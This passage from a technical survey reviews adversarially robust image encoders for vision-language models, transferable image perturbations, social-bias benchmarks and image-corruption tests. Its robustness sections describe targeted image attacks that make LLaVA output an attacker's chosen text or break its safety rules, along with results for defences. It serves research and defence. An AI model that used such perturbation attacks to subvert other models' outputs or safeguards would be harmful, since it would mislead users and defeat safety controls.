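$$\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2 .$$

If the original embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1. A change of that size can still alter the label when two candidates have close similarities, so the bound is useful only if training makes the shift small.

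They trained both methods for two passes through ImageNet with ten-step PGD, using about 0.2% of the computation needed to train the original CLIP. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) explains that this was a stronger recipe for TeCoA than Mao's own, which used two-step attacks at 1/255. The next table shows scores on clean images and after attacks at 4/255, with encoders trained at that limit. LLaVA-1.5, an open LVLM, produced the captions and answers. The classification figures are averages over 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

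| Encoder | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQA v2 (%) | Classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 → 3.1 | 74.5 → 0.0 | 73.1 → 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 → 35.3 | 63.2 → 31.7 | 54.2 → 31.9 |
| FARE | 102.4 → 40.9 | 68.3 → 30.5 | 61.1 → 32.4 |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is on clean images. Under attack the two are close, and TeCoA scores slightly higher on VQA v2. TeCoA also scores higher on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. Training FARE at 2/255 instead raises its clean accuracy on VQA v2 to 71.7% but lowers its accuracy under attack to 23.0%.

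Both encoders protected LLaVA much better against targeted attacks. In 10,000-step attacks at 4/255, using six target texts and 25 images for each, LLaVA produced the attacker's exact text every time with the original CLIP and never with either encoder trained at that limit. Its answers under attack could still be wrong, as the table shows. Both encoders also made LLaVA perform worse when there was no attack. On POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA. In a 2026 audit, Jia and colleagues likewise found that robust training made CLIP worse on naturally difficult photographs.

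### Robust encoders in 2026

Much of the later work combines the two ideas. PMG-AFT, for instance, trains on labels while keeping the model's predictions close to those of the original CLIP, according to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, add whole captions to FARE. Their method, DAFT, minimises FARE's loss, multiplied by 0.5, plus

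$$\max\big(\cos(a,n)-\cos(a,p)+m,\ 0\big)$$

where $a$ is the embedding of the attacked image, $p$ that of its own caption, $n$ that of the most similar wrong caption in the batch, and $m$ a margin of 0.2. If the similarities are 0.30 for the right caption and 0.25 for the wrong one, the loss is 0.15, and training continues to push them apart.

Wang's team trained every method on COCO and attacked LLaVA-1.5 in two stages of 100 steps each. With perturbations limited to 4/255, DAFT averaged 24.5% accuracy under attack on four question-answering datasets, compared with 23.6% for FARE and 0.4% for the original CLIP. On clean images, DAFT averaged 47.5%, FARE 48.1% and CLIP 55.3%. Only 1,000 examples per dataset were attacked, so sampling error could account for part of DAFT's 0.9-point lead over FARE. At 2/255, FARE's loss alone gave 29.0%, the caption loss alone 24.2%, and both together 30.1%,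 so most of DAFT's robustness comes from FARE's loss.

Larger gains came from giving up compatibility with the original CLIP. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue that having to stay close to CLIP's embeddings limits how robust an encoder can become. They used AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder adversarially trained on web-scale image-text data, and trained LLaVA's connector and language model to work with it. The table shows averages over two captioning datasets (CIDEr) and four question-answering datasets (%), with attacks at 8/255. The weaker attack uses 100 steps and one reference answer. The stronger one uses several reference answers, then attacks the remaining examples again with more precise arithmetic.

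| Model | Captions: clean | Weaker attack | Stronger attack | Answers: clean | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| The same, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

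FARE's caption score under the stronger attack was a third of its score under the weaker one. Robustness scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers use the same attacks and the same perturbation limits.

AdvXLCLIP-L and FARE differ both in how much adversarial training they received and in whether they were constrained to stay close to CLIP, so AdvXLCLIP-L's lead doesn't prove that the constraint limited FARE's robustness. Another encoder in the study was adversarially trained only on ImageNet, without the constraint, and was less robust than FARE under the stronger attack. That encoder was also smaller, but the result suggests that large-scale training on images with text matters more than removing the constraint.

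Adversarial training of LLaVA itself helped only when the image encoder was already robust. With the standard CLIP encoder, it lowered the caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and left robustness against the stronger attack at zero. Even with AdvXLCLIP-L, updating the encoder during this training made captions less robust, so Malik's team kept the encoder fixed and trained only the connector and the language model.

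Malik and colleagues also tested a defence for ordinary models that needs less computation: adding random noise to each image before the model processes it. This raised LLaVA's near-zero scores to levels comparable with those of robust models, even when the attacker expected noise and averaged over many noisy copies. But it failed against attackers with full knowledge of the defence, so they recommend it only where the attacker lacks that knowledge.

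Other attackers alter images to make a model break its safety rules. Robust encoders reduced harmful outputs in tests by both Malik's and Schlarmann's teams, though Schlarmann's team calls its test preliminary.

### Whether perturbations transfer

An attacker who can't obtain a model's weights may compute a perturbation on an open model and try it on the target. When Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA images they had computed against OpenFlamingo, LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO fell from about 115 to 25.5. Images computed against LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from about 80 to 8.3. The two have different language models but the same CLIP encoder, which probably explains much of the transfer. With a FARE encoder, LLaVA scored as high on the OpenFlamingo images as on clean ones, but this was an easy test because the attack had targeted the original CLIP.

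In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) used a CLIP model to compute perturbations that changed only about 1% of the pixels in each of 300 COCO images, then tested them on six open LVLMs. As judged by GPT-4, caption consistency fell by up to 58.6 points and answer correctness by up to 44.3. GPT-4o's ratings of how natural the images looked fell from 3.65 to below 2.9 on a four-point scale, although the paper calls the changes imperceptible.

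Evidence on closed models is more limited. Schlarmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Dong and colleagues successfully attacked Google's Bard, but with large perturbations. The 2026 experiments described here all attacked open models, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed on current closed models.

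## Measuring social bias in models that write answers, 2023–2026

Association scores computed from CLIP's embeddings don't apply to the text that LVLMs write. The standard test for these models is to change only the perceived group of the person in an image and compare the answers. Suppose a model has to say whether each person is a CEO or a secretary. If it answers "CEO" for 60 of 100 pictures of men and for 40 of 100 otherwise identical pictures of women, the 20-point gap must come from the person's apparent gender or from chance.

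Pictures that differ only in the person's gender or race are hard to get, because in ordinary photographs the background, clothes and pose vary with both. For instance, kitchen utensils appear more often with women, so a model that mentions cooking when shown a woman may just be describing the utensils.

### How the benchmarks control the image

PAIRS (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) contains parallel images of people of different races and genders in similar scenes. Its prompts include the CEO question and a request for a story about the picture. GenderBias-VL (2025) also compares counterfactual versions of an input, but only for gender. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* that many datasets of this kind consist of generated images. Such images can differ from real photographs and carry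 the image generator's own biases.

VisBias (2025) uses real photographs, with direct questions and indirect ones, such as a request to describe the image. The scenes are natural, but the background and clothing vary between groups.

VLBiasBench and SB-Bench derive from BBQ, a 2022 text benchmark with three answer options, one of which is that the question can't be answered. According to *DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), VLBiasBench is the largest benchmark of its kind and uses generated images, while SB-Bench uses real ones. An SB-Bench item might show several people and ask who is more intelligent. A model does well on such questions by declining to judge people without evidence.

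To combine real photographs with tight control, Chen and colleagues collected eight photographs for each of six occupations and had a Gemini image model edit only the face. They made ten versions of each photograph, one of a man and one of a woman for each of five racial groups, with the same clothes, pose, lighting and background. The intended race and gender were both recognisable in 97.9% of the 480 images. The edits can still change a person's apparent age or expression, and the team allowed small changes to hairstyles, so differences in the answers may not come from race or gender alone.

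In one task, models were given two versions of the same photograph, showing people from different demographic groups, and had to choose who earns more, who is better educated or whom a user would feel more comfortable approaching. On income, they favoured men and usually ranked Black women below whichever group they were paired with. In a typical pairing, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose one group as the higher earner about 93% of the time. On the question of whom a user would feel safer approaching, the models favoured women.

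Forced choices between faces exaggerate small preferences. A model that consistently put one face at $60,000 and another at $59,000 would pick the first as the higher-paid every time. Other tasks therefore showed models one face at a time. When models picked a salary bracket, they again gave men higher ones. When they recommended an exact salary from a portrait and a short biography, changing only the face changed the amount, most of all for CEOs, but the size and direction of the change varied between models and occupations.

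Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's multiple-choice answers on their edited images with its answers on VisBias, which uses uncontrolled photographs. The salary answers for each group diverged more from the overall distribution on VisBias than on the edited images, nearly five times as much for Black people. This suggests that much of the difference found in uncontrolled photographs comes from things other than the face. The results for education were mixed, with answers for Black people diverging more on the edited images.

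### Refusals

When a model refuses a prompt, there is no answer to compare. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) checked by hand how often models refused 300 random prompts from each of four benchmarks: SB-Bench, PAIRS, and two others with questions about a person's attributes, ModScan and VLA-gender. The table gives the refusal rates in percent.

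| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Gemma3-27B | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-Bench | 83 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| ModScan | 49 | 98 | 94 | 61 | 63 |
| VLA-gender | 97 | 98 | 90 | 86 | 71 |
| PAIRS | 52 | 81 | 35 | 41 | 61 |

Refusals shrink the sample and can also distort the results. If a model refuses mainly when a picture invites a stereotype, its remaining answers make it look fairer than it is. Chen and colleagues had to discard 19.2% of their paired comparisons, mostly because of refusals, and on questions about safety the losses differed noticeably between racial groups.

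Hirota and colleagues count any answer that can't be used to compare groups as a refusal, including "Unsure", which can be the correct answer on SB-Bench. GPT-5's 83% refusal rate on SB-Bench could therefore consist largely of correct answers, and may not mean that the benchmark failed. Li and colleagues' SB-Bench scores of 95.8% for GPT-5.5 and 92.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fit this reading. Refusals are more clearly a problem for PAIRS, where a question such as "CEO or secretary?" requires one of two answers.

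### A photograph as context

Hirota and colleagues used an alternative method in which the prompt begins "I've attached my photo" and then asks for something unrelated to the photo, so the photo only gives the model a hint about the user. The photos came from FairFace, the dataset of labelled faces that OpenAI had used to test CLIP. When comparing men and women, the team kept the mix of ages and races the same.

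There were three tasks. In the first, the model wrote a short story about an imaginary person, and a separate language model, Qwen3-32B, extracted the character's job, field of study, education, family situation and personality. In the second, the model explained a college-level term, such as "entropy", and Qwen3-32B judged which user had received the more technical explanation. In the third, the model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam benchmark, and its accuracy was compared between groups. None of the five models in the refusal test refused any of the sampled prompts.

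The bias score is the total variation distance, which measures how far a distribution is from an even one. For an attribute $e$, such as the job "engineer", let $p_a$ be the proportion of the stories containing it that went to users in group $a$. With $k$ groups, the normalised score is

$$T(e)=\frac{1}{1-1/k}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a=1}^{k}\left|p_a-\frac{1}{k}\right|$$

Suppose engineers appear in 60 stories for men and 20 for women. The proportions are 0.75 and 0.25. Each differs from an even split by 0.25, so half the sum of the differences is 0.25. The largest possible value with two groups is 0.5, and dividing by that maximum gives 0.5, or 50 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. The story score is the average over all the jobs, traits and other attributes. The table shows six of the 20 models, with scores rounded to one decimal place.

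| Model | Stories: gender | Stories: race | Terms: gender | Terms: race | Exam: gender | Exam: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 28.4 | 27.8 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.6 | 23.7 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3 | 19.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
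| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Averaged across gender and race, the 16 open models had a bias score of 29.3 on stories, compared with 19.0 for the four proprietary models. The averages were 1.7 and 0.9 on exam questions and nearly equal on explanations. Hirota and colleagues suggest that continuous monitoring may explain the proprietary models' lower scores, but they did not test this. Adding an instruction not to judge people by their appearance barely helped, lowering Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gender score on stories from 27.3 to 25.2.

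### What chance alone would give

A score above zero isn't enough to show bias, because chance can also produce one, and the paper reports neither a chance baseline nor a significance test. An attribute that occurs in only one story scores 100 because it belongs entirely to one group. If gender had no effect, a job that occurred in ten stories would still score 25 on average, and one that occurred in 100 stories would score 8. With seven racial groups, a job that occurred in 50 stories would score about 16 by chance, close to GPT-5's race score of 16.8.

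A model that invents many rare jobs and traits can look more biased than one that repeats a few common ones. A permutation test like WEAT's would show how much of the score is noise. Until someone runs one, the kinds of job in the stories are better evidence of bias than the size of the score. Stories for men more often featured a mechanic and stories for women a nurse, which is consistent with gender stereotypes.

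The published formula for scoring explanations treats each term separately, with 100 comparisons between men and women per term. Chance alone would give a score of about 8, but 17 of the 20 models have gender scores below that, so the team probably pooled the comparisons. If they pooled all 2,000 comparisons in a subject, chance would give about 1.8, and several models averaged only slightly more.

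Hirota and colleagues also conclude that bias grows as tasks become more open-ended, because the average scores were 27.2 for stories, 4.7 for explanations and 1.5 for exam questions. But the three scales aren't comparable. Rare attributes raise the story scores, while accuracy of 90% for one gender and 80% for the other, a large gap, would score only 5.9 on the exam scale.

### Whether every difference is bias

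The method assumes that an unbiased model's answers to such prompts would not depend on the user's group. Hirota and colleagues argue that a face gives no information about what a person knows or likes, so a model that adapts its answer to the face must be relying on a stereotype. They do not count it as bias when the model matches the character's gender or race to the user's, because that may be ordinary personalisation.

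The argument is convincing for explanations and exam questions, since a woman's face is no reason to explain entropy more simply. But the team left age out of the test because it is reasonable to simplify an explanation for a child. Differences in answers between groups therefore count as bias only when group membership is irrelevant to the task, and someone has to judge whether it is.

The exception for personalisation makes the story scores harder to interpret. A model might always give the character the user's gender and write 90% of its nurses as women. Women would then receive more stories about nurses, even though the model adapts only the character's gender to the user. This would reflect a real stereotype in how the model writes about women in general. A prompt that fixed the character's gender would separate that stereotype from a difference in how the model treats its users.

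The score also gives harmless and harmful differences the same weight. GPT-4o more often made characters "curious" for women and "thoughtful" for men, and in one example it made the character poor for a Black user and middle-class for a White user. Li and colleagues define bias more narrowly, as a harmful judgement about an individual made without enough evidence.

### Image models that refuse to judge but agree to edit

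A model that refuses to judge someone's sexual orientation can still use stereotypes about it. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026), accepted for EMNLP 2026, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini. When asked whether the person in a picture was gay or straight, using 150 generated faces, both models consistently refused, usually on the grounds that appearance doesn't reveal sexual orientation. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, Gemini refused 92% of the time and GPT 91%.

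The team then asked the models to edit 1,002 generated faces to make each person "look" gay or straight and also Hispanic, Black, White or Asian. Gemini refused at most about 0.1% of the requests. GPT refused 17% to 30% even after five tries, depending on the source of the faces. It refused requests for "gay" more often than for "straight", and sometimes gave different responses to the same request.

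To find out whether the edits followed a pattern, Datta and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the "gay" images from the "straight" ones, which they did correctly 83% to 88% of the time. As a chance baseline, classifiers also had to separate two halves of the "gay" images, or two halves of the "straight" ones, and were right 50% to 53% of the time.

A model can hardly carry out such a request without changing something visible. The prompt also ruled out flags, symbols and extra people, which the models had added in a pilot study, so the main thing left to change was the person's appearance. The classifier results therefore show that the models have consistent visual stereotypes and will produce them on request, but not that they apply these stereotypes to people unprompted.

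In another experiment, the models had to describe each edited person as a character in a novel, with no mention of sexual orientation in the prompt. KhudaBukhsh reports in *AI models alter faces to give people stereotypical ‘gay,’ ‘straight’ or ‘criminal’* that the descriptions mentioned fashion and theatre more often for the "gay" images and sport more often for the "straight" ones. The models also complied with more than 97% of requests to make people look as if they did or didn't have a criminal record. All the main experiments used generated faces, so the results may not hold for photographs of real people.

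These findings also matter for benchmarks made by editing faces. Chen and colleagues edited faces with an image model from the Gemini family, which could have added stereotyped expressions or hairstyles along with the intended change. They checked the effect of changed expressions and found similar patterns in the multiple-choice results with other editors. A fault in one editor is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the editors could share a stereotype.

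### Questions that adapt to the model

Fixed benchmarks become less useful as scores approach 100%. DeepBias, from Li and colleagues, instead writes new questions in response to a model's answers. Each question concerns a harmful trait or behaviour, and the options are yes, no and "cannot determine". The correct answer is always "cannot determine" because the picture never contains enough evidence.

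One language model, trained with direct preference optimization, writes the questions. The training makes it more likely to produce the kind of questions that the model under test answered with a yes or no. A second language model then rewrites each question over three turns, taking the earlier answers into account. In one case, a question about whether a person has difficulty learning new technology became one about whether a volunteer at a technology class would expect that person to need more help than the others.

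For questions about age, this process lowered InternVL3-8B's accuracy from 92.2% to 46.0% and Gemma-3-27B's from 89.6% to 51.3%. The scores of models not used in the search are more informative, as with the questions that volunteers wrote to fool VQA models. On DeepBiasBench, a fixed set of 55,204 items that the team built using five open models, GPT-5.5 scored 91.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 91.0% and Llama-3.2-11B 12.9%.

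This accuracy is a doubtful measure of social bias. DeepBias counts every yes or no as biased, whichever group the person belongs to. In one example, the police stopped a person outside a supermarket, and the question is whether he committed a crime. A model that answered "no" for every face would get the lowest possible score, although it would treat all groups alike and accuse nobody. The dataset has pictures of different groups for each question, so the team could have compared the answers between groups. The published scores instead measure how readily a model makes a judgement without evidence.

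### Examples in the prompt

People often put a few worked examples in a prompt to show a model what kind of answer they want. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested whether the gender of the people in these examples affects the output. They gave six open LVLMs up to eight images with accompanying text and measured the error rate on men minus the error rate on women, so a negative result means a higher error rate on women.

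The effect was strongest for pronouns. In one test, the model was given an image of a person at work and had to choose "his" or "her" to complete a phrase such as "the doctor and his/her stethoscope". Without examples, MiniCPM's gender gap was −27.5 points. Eight examples showing only women moved it to +27.2. In most models, errors rose mainly for the gender missing from the examples. The same pattern appeared in captions on a much smaller scale, and there was no effect in question answering.

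Copying from the examples could explain much of this. After eight examples that contain "her", the model is likely to write "her" whatever the next image shows, while answers without gendered words would be unaffected.

Choosing examples by their similarity to the new image did not reduce the bias. The pool of captioned examples had 538 images of men and 267 of women, so this method mostly selected images of men. Replacing the photographs in the examples with generated images reduced the gap in three of the four models tested, but by at most 0.9 points.

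### Do the scores measure the same thing?

Li and colleagues ran seven models on three benchmarks. The figures are average accuracies in percent, and higher is better.

| Model | SB-Bench | VLBiasBench | DeepBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8 | 94.1 | 91.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5 | 93.3 | 90.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7 | 98.6 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 89.1 | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Base | 82.9 | 75.0 | 61.5 |
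| InternVL3-8B | 80.6 | 91.1 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 78.5 | 82.0 | 71.1 |

The three proprietary models take the top three places on every benchmark, but the order of the open models changes. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.86 between SB-Bench and DeepBiasBench and 0.61 between SB-Bench and VLBiasBench, though seven models are too few for precise figures. These benchmarks also derive from BBQ and use a similar scoring rule, so they should agree more than most benchmarks do.

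Agreement is much weaker between different kinds of task. In the photograph-as-context tests, the correlations between a model's scores on stories, explanations and exam questions ranged from −0.11 to 0.21. The direction of a bias can also depend on the format. When GPT-5 compared two edited faces, it tended to choose the man as better educated, but when Chen and colleagues showed it one face at a time, it assigned women a higher level of education. A claim that one model is less biased than another therefore needs to specify the task. A model with a low score may also still have internal gender associations that its answers don't reveal.

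Some apparent disagreements between datasets are only noise. Xiang and colleagues report that three of their six models favoured different genders on two caption datasets. The smaller dataset has 119 test images of each gender, and each of those three models had a gap of 0.84 points on it, which is one image.

How researchers label answers can matter as much as how they label people. One study counts "unsure" as a refusal, while another counts it as a correct answer. Xiang and colleagues count a caption with no gendered word as correct, so a model can improve its score by writing "person". Generated example images led most models to avoid gendered words in this way, so the team also calculated the gap using only captions that mentioned gender.

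Automatic judges seem to be a smaller problem, at least in the tests by Hirota and colleagues. Qwen3-32B agreed with people on 97 of 100 pairs of explanations, and story scores from two other language models correlated with Qwen3-32B's at 0.96 or higher. However, the human check did not cover the extraction of story attributes. If a judge listed "software engineer" and "software developer" as separate jobs, each would appear less often, and the score expected by chance would rise.

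None of these experiments followed a real decision that someone made with a model's help. The salary recommendations come closest, along with a study that KhudaBukhsh describes, in which four models made biased judgements from faces, and those judgements affected their choices about employment and investment. In both cases, the models were responding to researchers' prompts. An employer who gave a model a candidate's portrait and accepted its salary figure could pass the bias on to the candidate. Measuring that harm would require data on how often employers do this and what they would have paid without the model.

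## Image damage and language priors in large models, 2023–2026

Expectations from stereotypes or ordinary knowledge can lead an LVLM to an answer the picture doesn't support. For example, a model can report four legs on an animal shown with five. Image damage may add to the problem because it leaves less evidence against the expected answer.

### Forty-nine kinds of image damage

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measures how 49 changes to an image affect open LVLMs. The changes include blur, noise, weather effects, compression, warping, blocked areas, altered colours and added text. Forty-two have low, medium and high strengths and seven are either on or off, giving 133 settings per model (42 × 3 + 7). The main comparison covers nine models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families.

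All the questions were multiple-choice. MMBench questions are mostly about things visible in the picture, and the nine models averaged 88% on 869 of them with intact images. MMMU-Pro has professional-level questions on subjects from science to the humanities, each with ten options. The models averaged 36% on a sample of 532.

This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on MMBench, averaged over three models in each of two families.

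| Change | Qwen3-VL: low | Medium | High | InternVL3.5: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Solarising (inverts bright pixels) | 5.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Shot noise (grain) | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
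| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Upsampling, which enlarges the image, did the most harm. At full strength it lowered every model's score by between 26 and 34 points. Elastic distortion, which warps the image, was nearly as harmful, while heavy compression had little effect. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the patches that image encoders use, because warping rearranges the content of a patch whereas compression leaves most of it in place. They did not test this explanation directly.

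The enlargement result needs some caution, because enlarging a picture doesn't in itself remove anything. The published parameters give only the enlargement factors (1.5, 3 and 6). If the program then crops the enlarged picture to the original size, a sixfold enlargement leaves 1/36 of the picture, and the models fail because the rest is missing.

Among the on-or-off changes, turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, inverting the colours by 10.1 and mirroring the picture by 6.9. Some of these errors may be accurate descriptions of the altered picture, because the benchmark keeps the original answers. A model loses a mark if it calls an inverted red car cyan, or places a mirrored cat on the right when the original was on the left.

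Model size did not determine robustness. The smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models each lost more than a tenth of their MMBench accuracy in 3.8% of settings, while the smallest InternVL3.5 model did so in 9.8%.

### Whether visible severity predicts the loss

The paper concludes that visible severity is a weak predictor of the loss in score. This is true when comparing different kinds of change. The mildest glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, far more than the heaviest compression lowered those of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models. Within one kind of change, however, a stronger version usually did more harm on MMBench, with an average rank correlation of 0.71 between strength and loss.

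Glass blur is the clearest exception, since its "low" level did the most harm. It shuffles nearby pixels as well as blurring them, and according to the published parameters, only the blur changes with the level. Stronger blur may smooth over the shuffled pixels, in which case "low" is not the mildest level.

On MMMU-Pro the correlation was only 0.34, and in 56% of cases the loss did not rise steadily from low to high strength. Strength still had some effect, because three different losses in random order would fail to rise steadily 83% of the time, or in five of their six possible orders. Most of the losses were so small that a handful of questions could change their order. The team fixed the random seeds, which makes the results repeatable but doesn't remove the uncertainty from having few questions.

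### How much of a score needs the picture

Saxena and colleagues also ran every model with the images removed. They call the difference in accuracy the visual gain, and use it to express the harm from a damaged image as a share of what the image contributes:

$$\mathrm{VG}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{intact}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no image}},\qquad \mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{intact}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{damaged}}}{\mathrm{VG}}\times 100\%$$

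Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, scored 90.2% on MMBench with the images and 42.0% without them, a gain of 48.2 points. The strongest enlargement lowered its score by 30.2 points, or 63% of that gain.

Having the image raised accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where the models kept about two-thirds of their accuracy without it. This explains most of the difference between the two benchmarks in accuracy lost to image damage, because damage can't remove much more accuracy than the image provides. However, damage often removed a larger share of the gain on MMMU-Pro. The strongest zoom blur removed 78% of it, compared with 25% on MMBench.

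A small gain measures only how much a particular model benefits from the image, so it doesn't prove that the questions can be answered from text. The models got nearly two-thirds of the MMMU-Pro questions wrong, and some of those may need a picture that the models failed to use. Results from Qwen3-VL-8B support this, because extra reasoning apparently helped it use the pictures. The version that reasons at length before answering scored 50.0% on MMMU-Pro, compared with 35.2% for the standard version, and its largest loss from a damaged image was 23.1 points, compared with 9.

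Another test swaps images between questions. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a 2021 version, the Perceptual Score, in *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, a survey of models that neglect one of their inputs. This version shuffles one input across the test examples after training, and a large fall in accuracy means that the model depended on that input. Unlike a blank or missing image, a swapped one is the kind of input the model normally receives. But it can mislead the model. If the new photograph shows a red car, the model may answer "red" to a question it would have guessed correctly without an image. Removing and swapping images can therefore give different results on the same benchmark.

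Even a large fall doesn't show that a model relates the question to the picture, since it might add up two separate guesses. EMAP, a 2020 method in the same survey, checks for this by testing whether a sum $g(q)+h(v)$ can stand in for the model, where $q$ is the question and $v$ the image. Suppose photograph 1 shows a green banana on a yellow plate and photograph 2 a yellow banana on a green plate. Let the sum represent the score for "green" minus the score for "yellow". To be right about the banana in photograph 1 and the plate in photograph 2, the model needs

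$$g(\text{banana})+h(1)+g(\text{plate})+h(2)>0 .$$

To be right about the other two, it needs

$$g(\text{banana})+h(2)+g(\text{plate})+h(1)<0 .$$

The left-hand sides are identical, so a model of this kind can't get all four questions right.

Images can also affect answers that have nothing to do with them. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents *MultiTrust-X*, a benchmark that includes a task asking for a private detail from earlier in the conversation. LLaVA-NeXT refused 51% of the time with text alone, 26% with an irrelevant image, and 1.5% with a relevant one. So LVLMs don't simply ignore images, even though their answers often fail to reflect what an image shows.

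### Counting the parts of altered objects

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar things so that the well-known answer became wrong, whereas VQA-CP changed the answer frequencies. Their 1,392 images include dogs with five legs, Adidas-like logos with four stripes and chessboards with a missing piece. People checked the generated images and rejected poor or debatable ones.

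The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Earlier tests often put a misleading claim in the question, which made it hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from the wording or from the model's priors.

Vo and colleagues first tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five scored 100% on 66 unaltered images. They averaged 17% on the altered set, where about 76% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. The team later added GPT-5 and Grok-4. The table gives accuracy in percent.

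| Subject | First five models, average | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1 | 15.0 |
| Flags | 9.3 | 25.8 |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 26.3 | 84.7 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3 | 18.2 |
| Optical illusions | 50.9 | 48.5 |
| Grids with one odd cell | 22.4 | 18.2 |
| Average | 17.1 | 30.7 |

Half of the optical illusions in this set are unaltered. The first five models averaged 78% on those and 24% on the altered ones. Excluding the unaltered illusions would lower the overall average to about 13%.

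GPT-5 improved mostly on chess and xiangqi pieces and still failed on almost all the animals. Grok-4 scored 17.7% overall, below o4-mini's 20.3%. GPT-5 and Grok-4 each have published scores for game boards and grids that are identical to two decimal places, so one of the columns may contain a copying error. Both models date from 2025, and the flagship models of 2026 may score differently.

Prompting the models to be more careful barely helped. Telling the first five models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from what is visible raised their average score by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it by 2.7 points. People who saw the images for a limited time scored between about 45% and 96%.

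Stronger help worked much better for GPT-4.1 than for o4-mini. The team gave GPT-4.1 labelled pictures of a normal animal and a five-legged one, along with a warning that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its accuracy on animals rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. With the same help, o4-mini improved only from 0.2% to 8.3%, and its responses sometimes contradicted the labels. The warning also makes guessing easier, since a model can add one to the usual number of legs without counting.

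### Objects that are named but absent

Another common test is to ask a model whether a picture contains an object that isn't there. The difficulty depends on the object, because a model that relies on expectations is more likely to falsely report a fork on a dining table than a giraffe.

Comparing a model's answers before and after an object is removed from an image can distinguish a general tendency to say "yes" from a failure to notice that the object is missing. Vo and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Ye-Bin and others removed common objects from their usual scenes and asked models yes-or-no questions about them. The models often answered that a removed object was still there.

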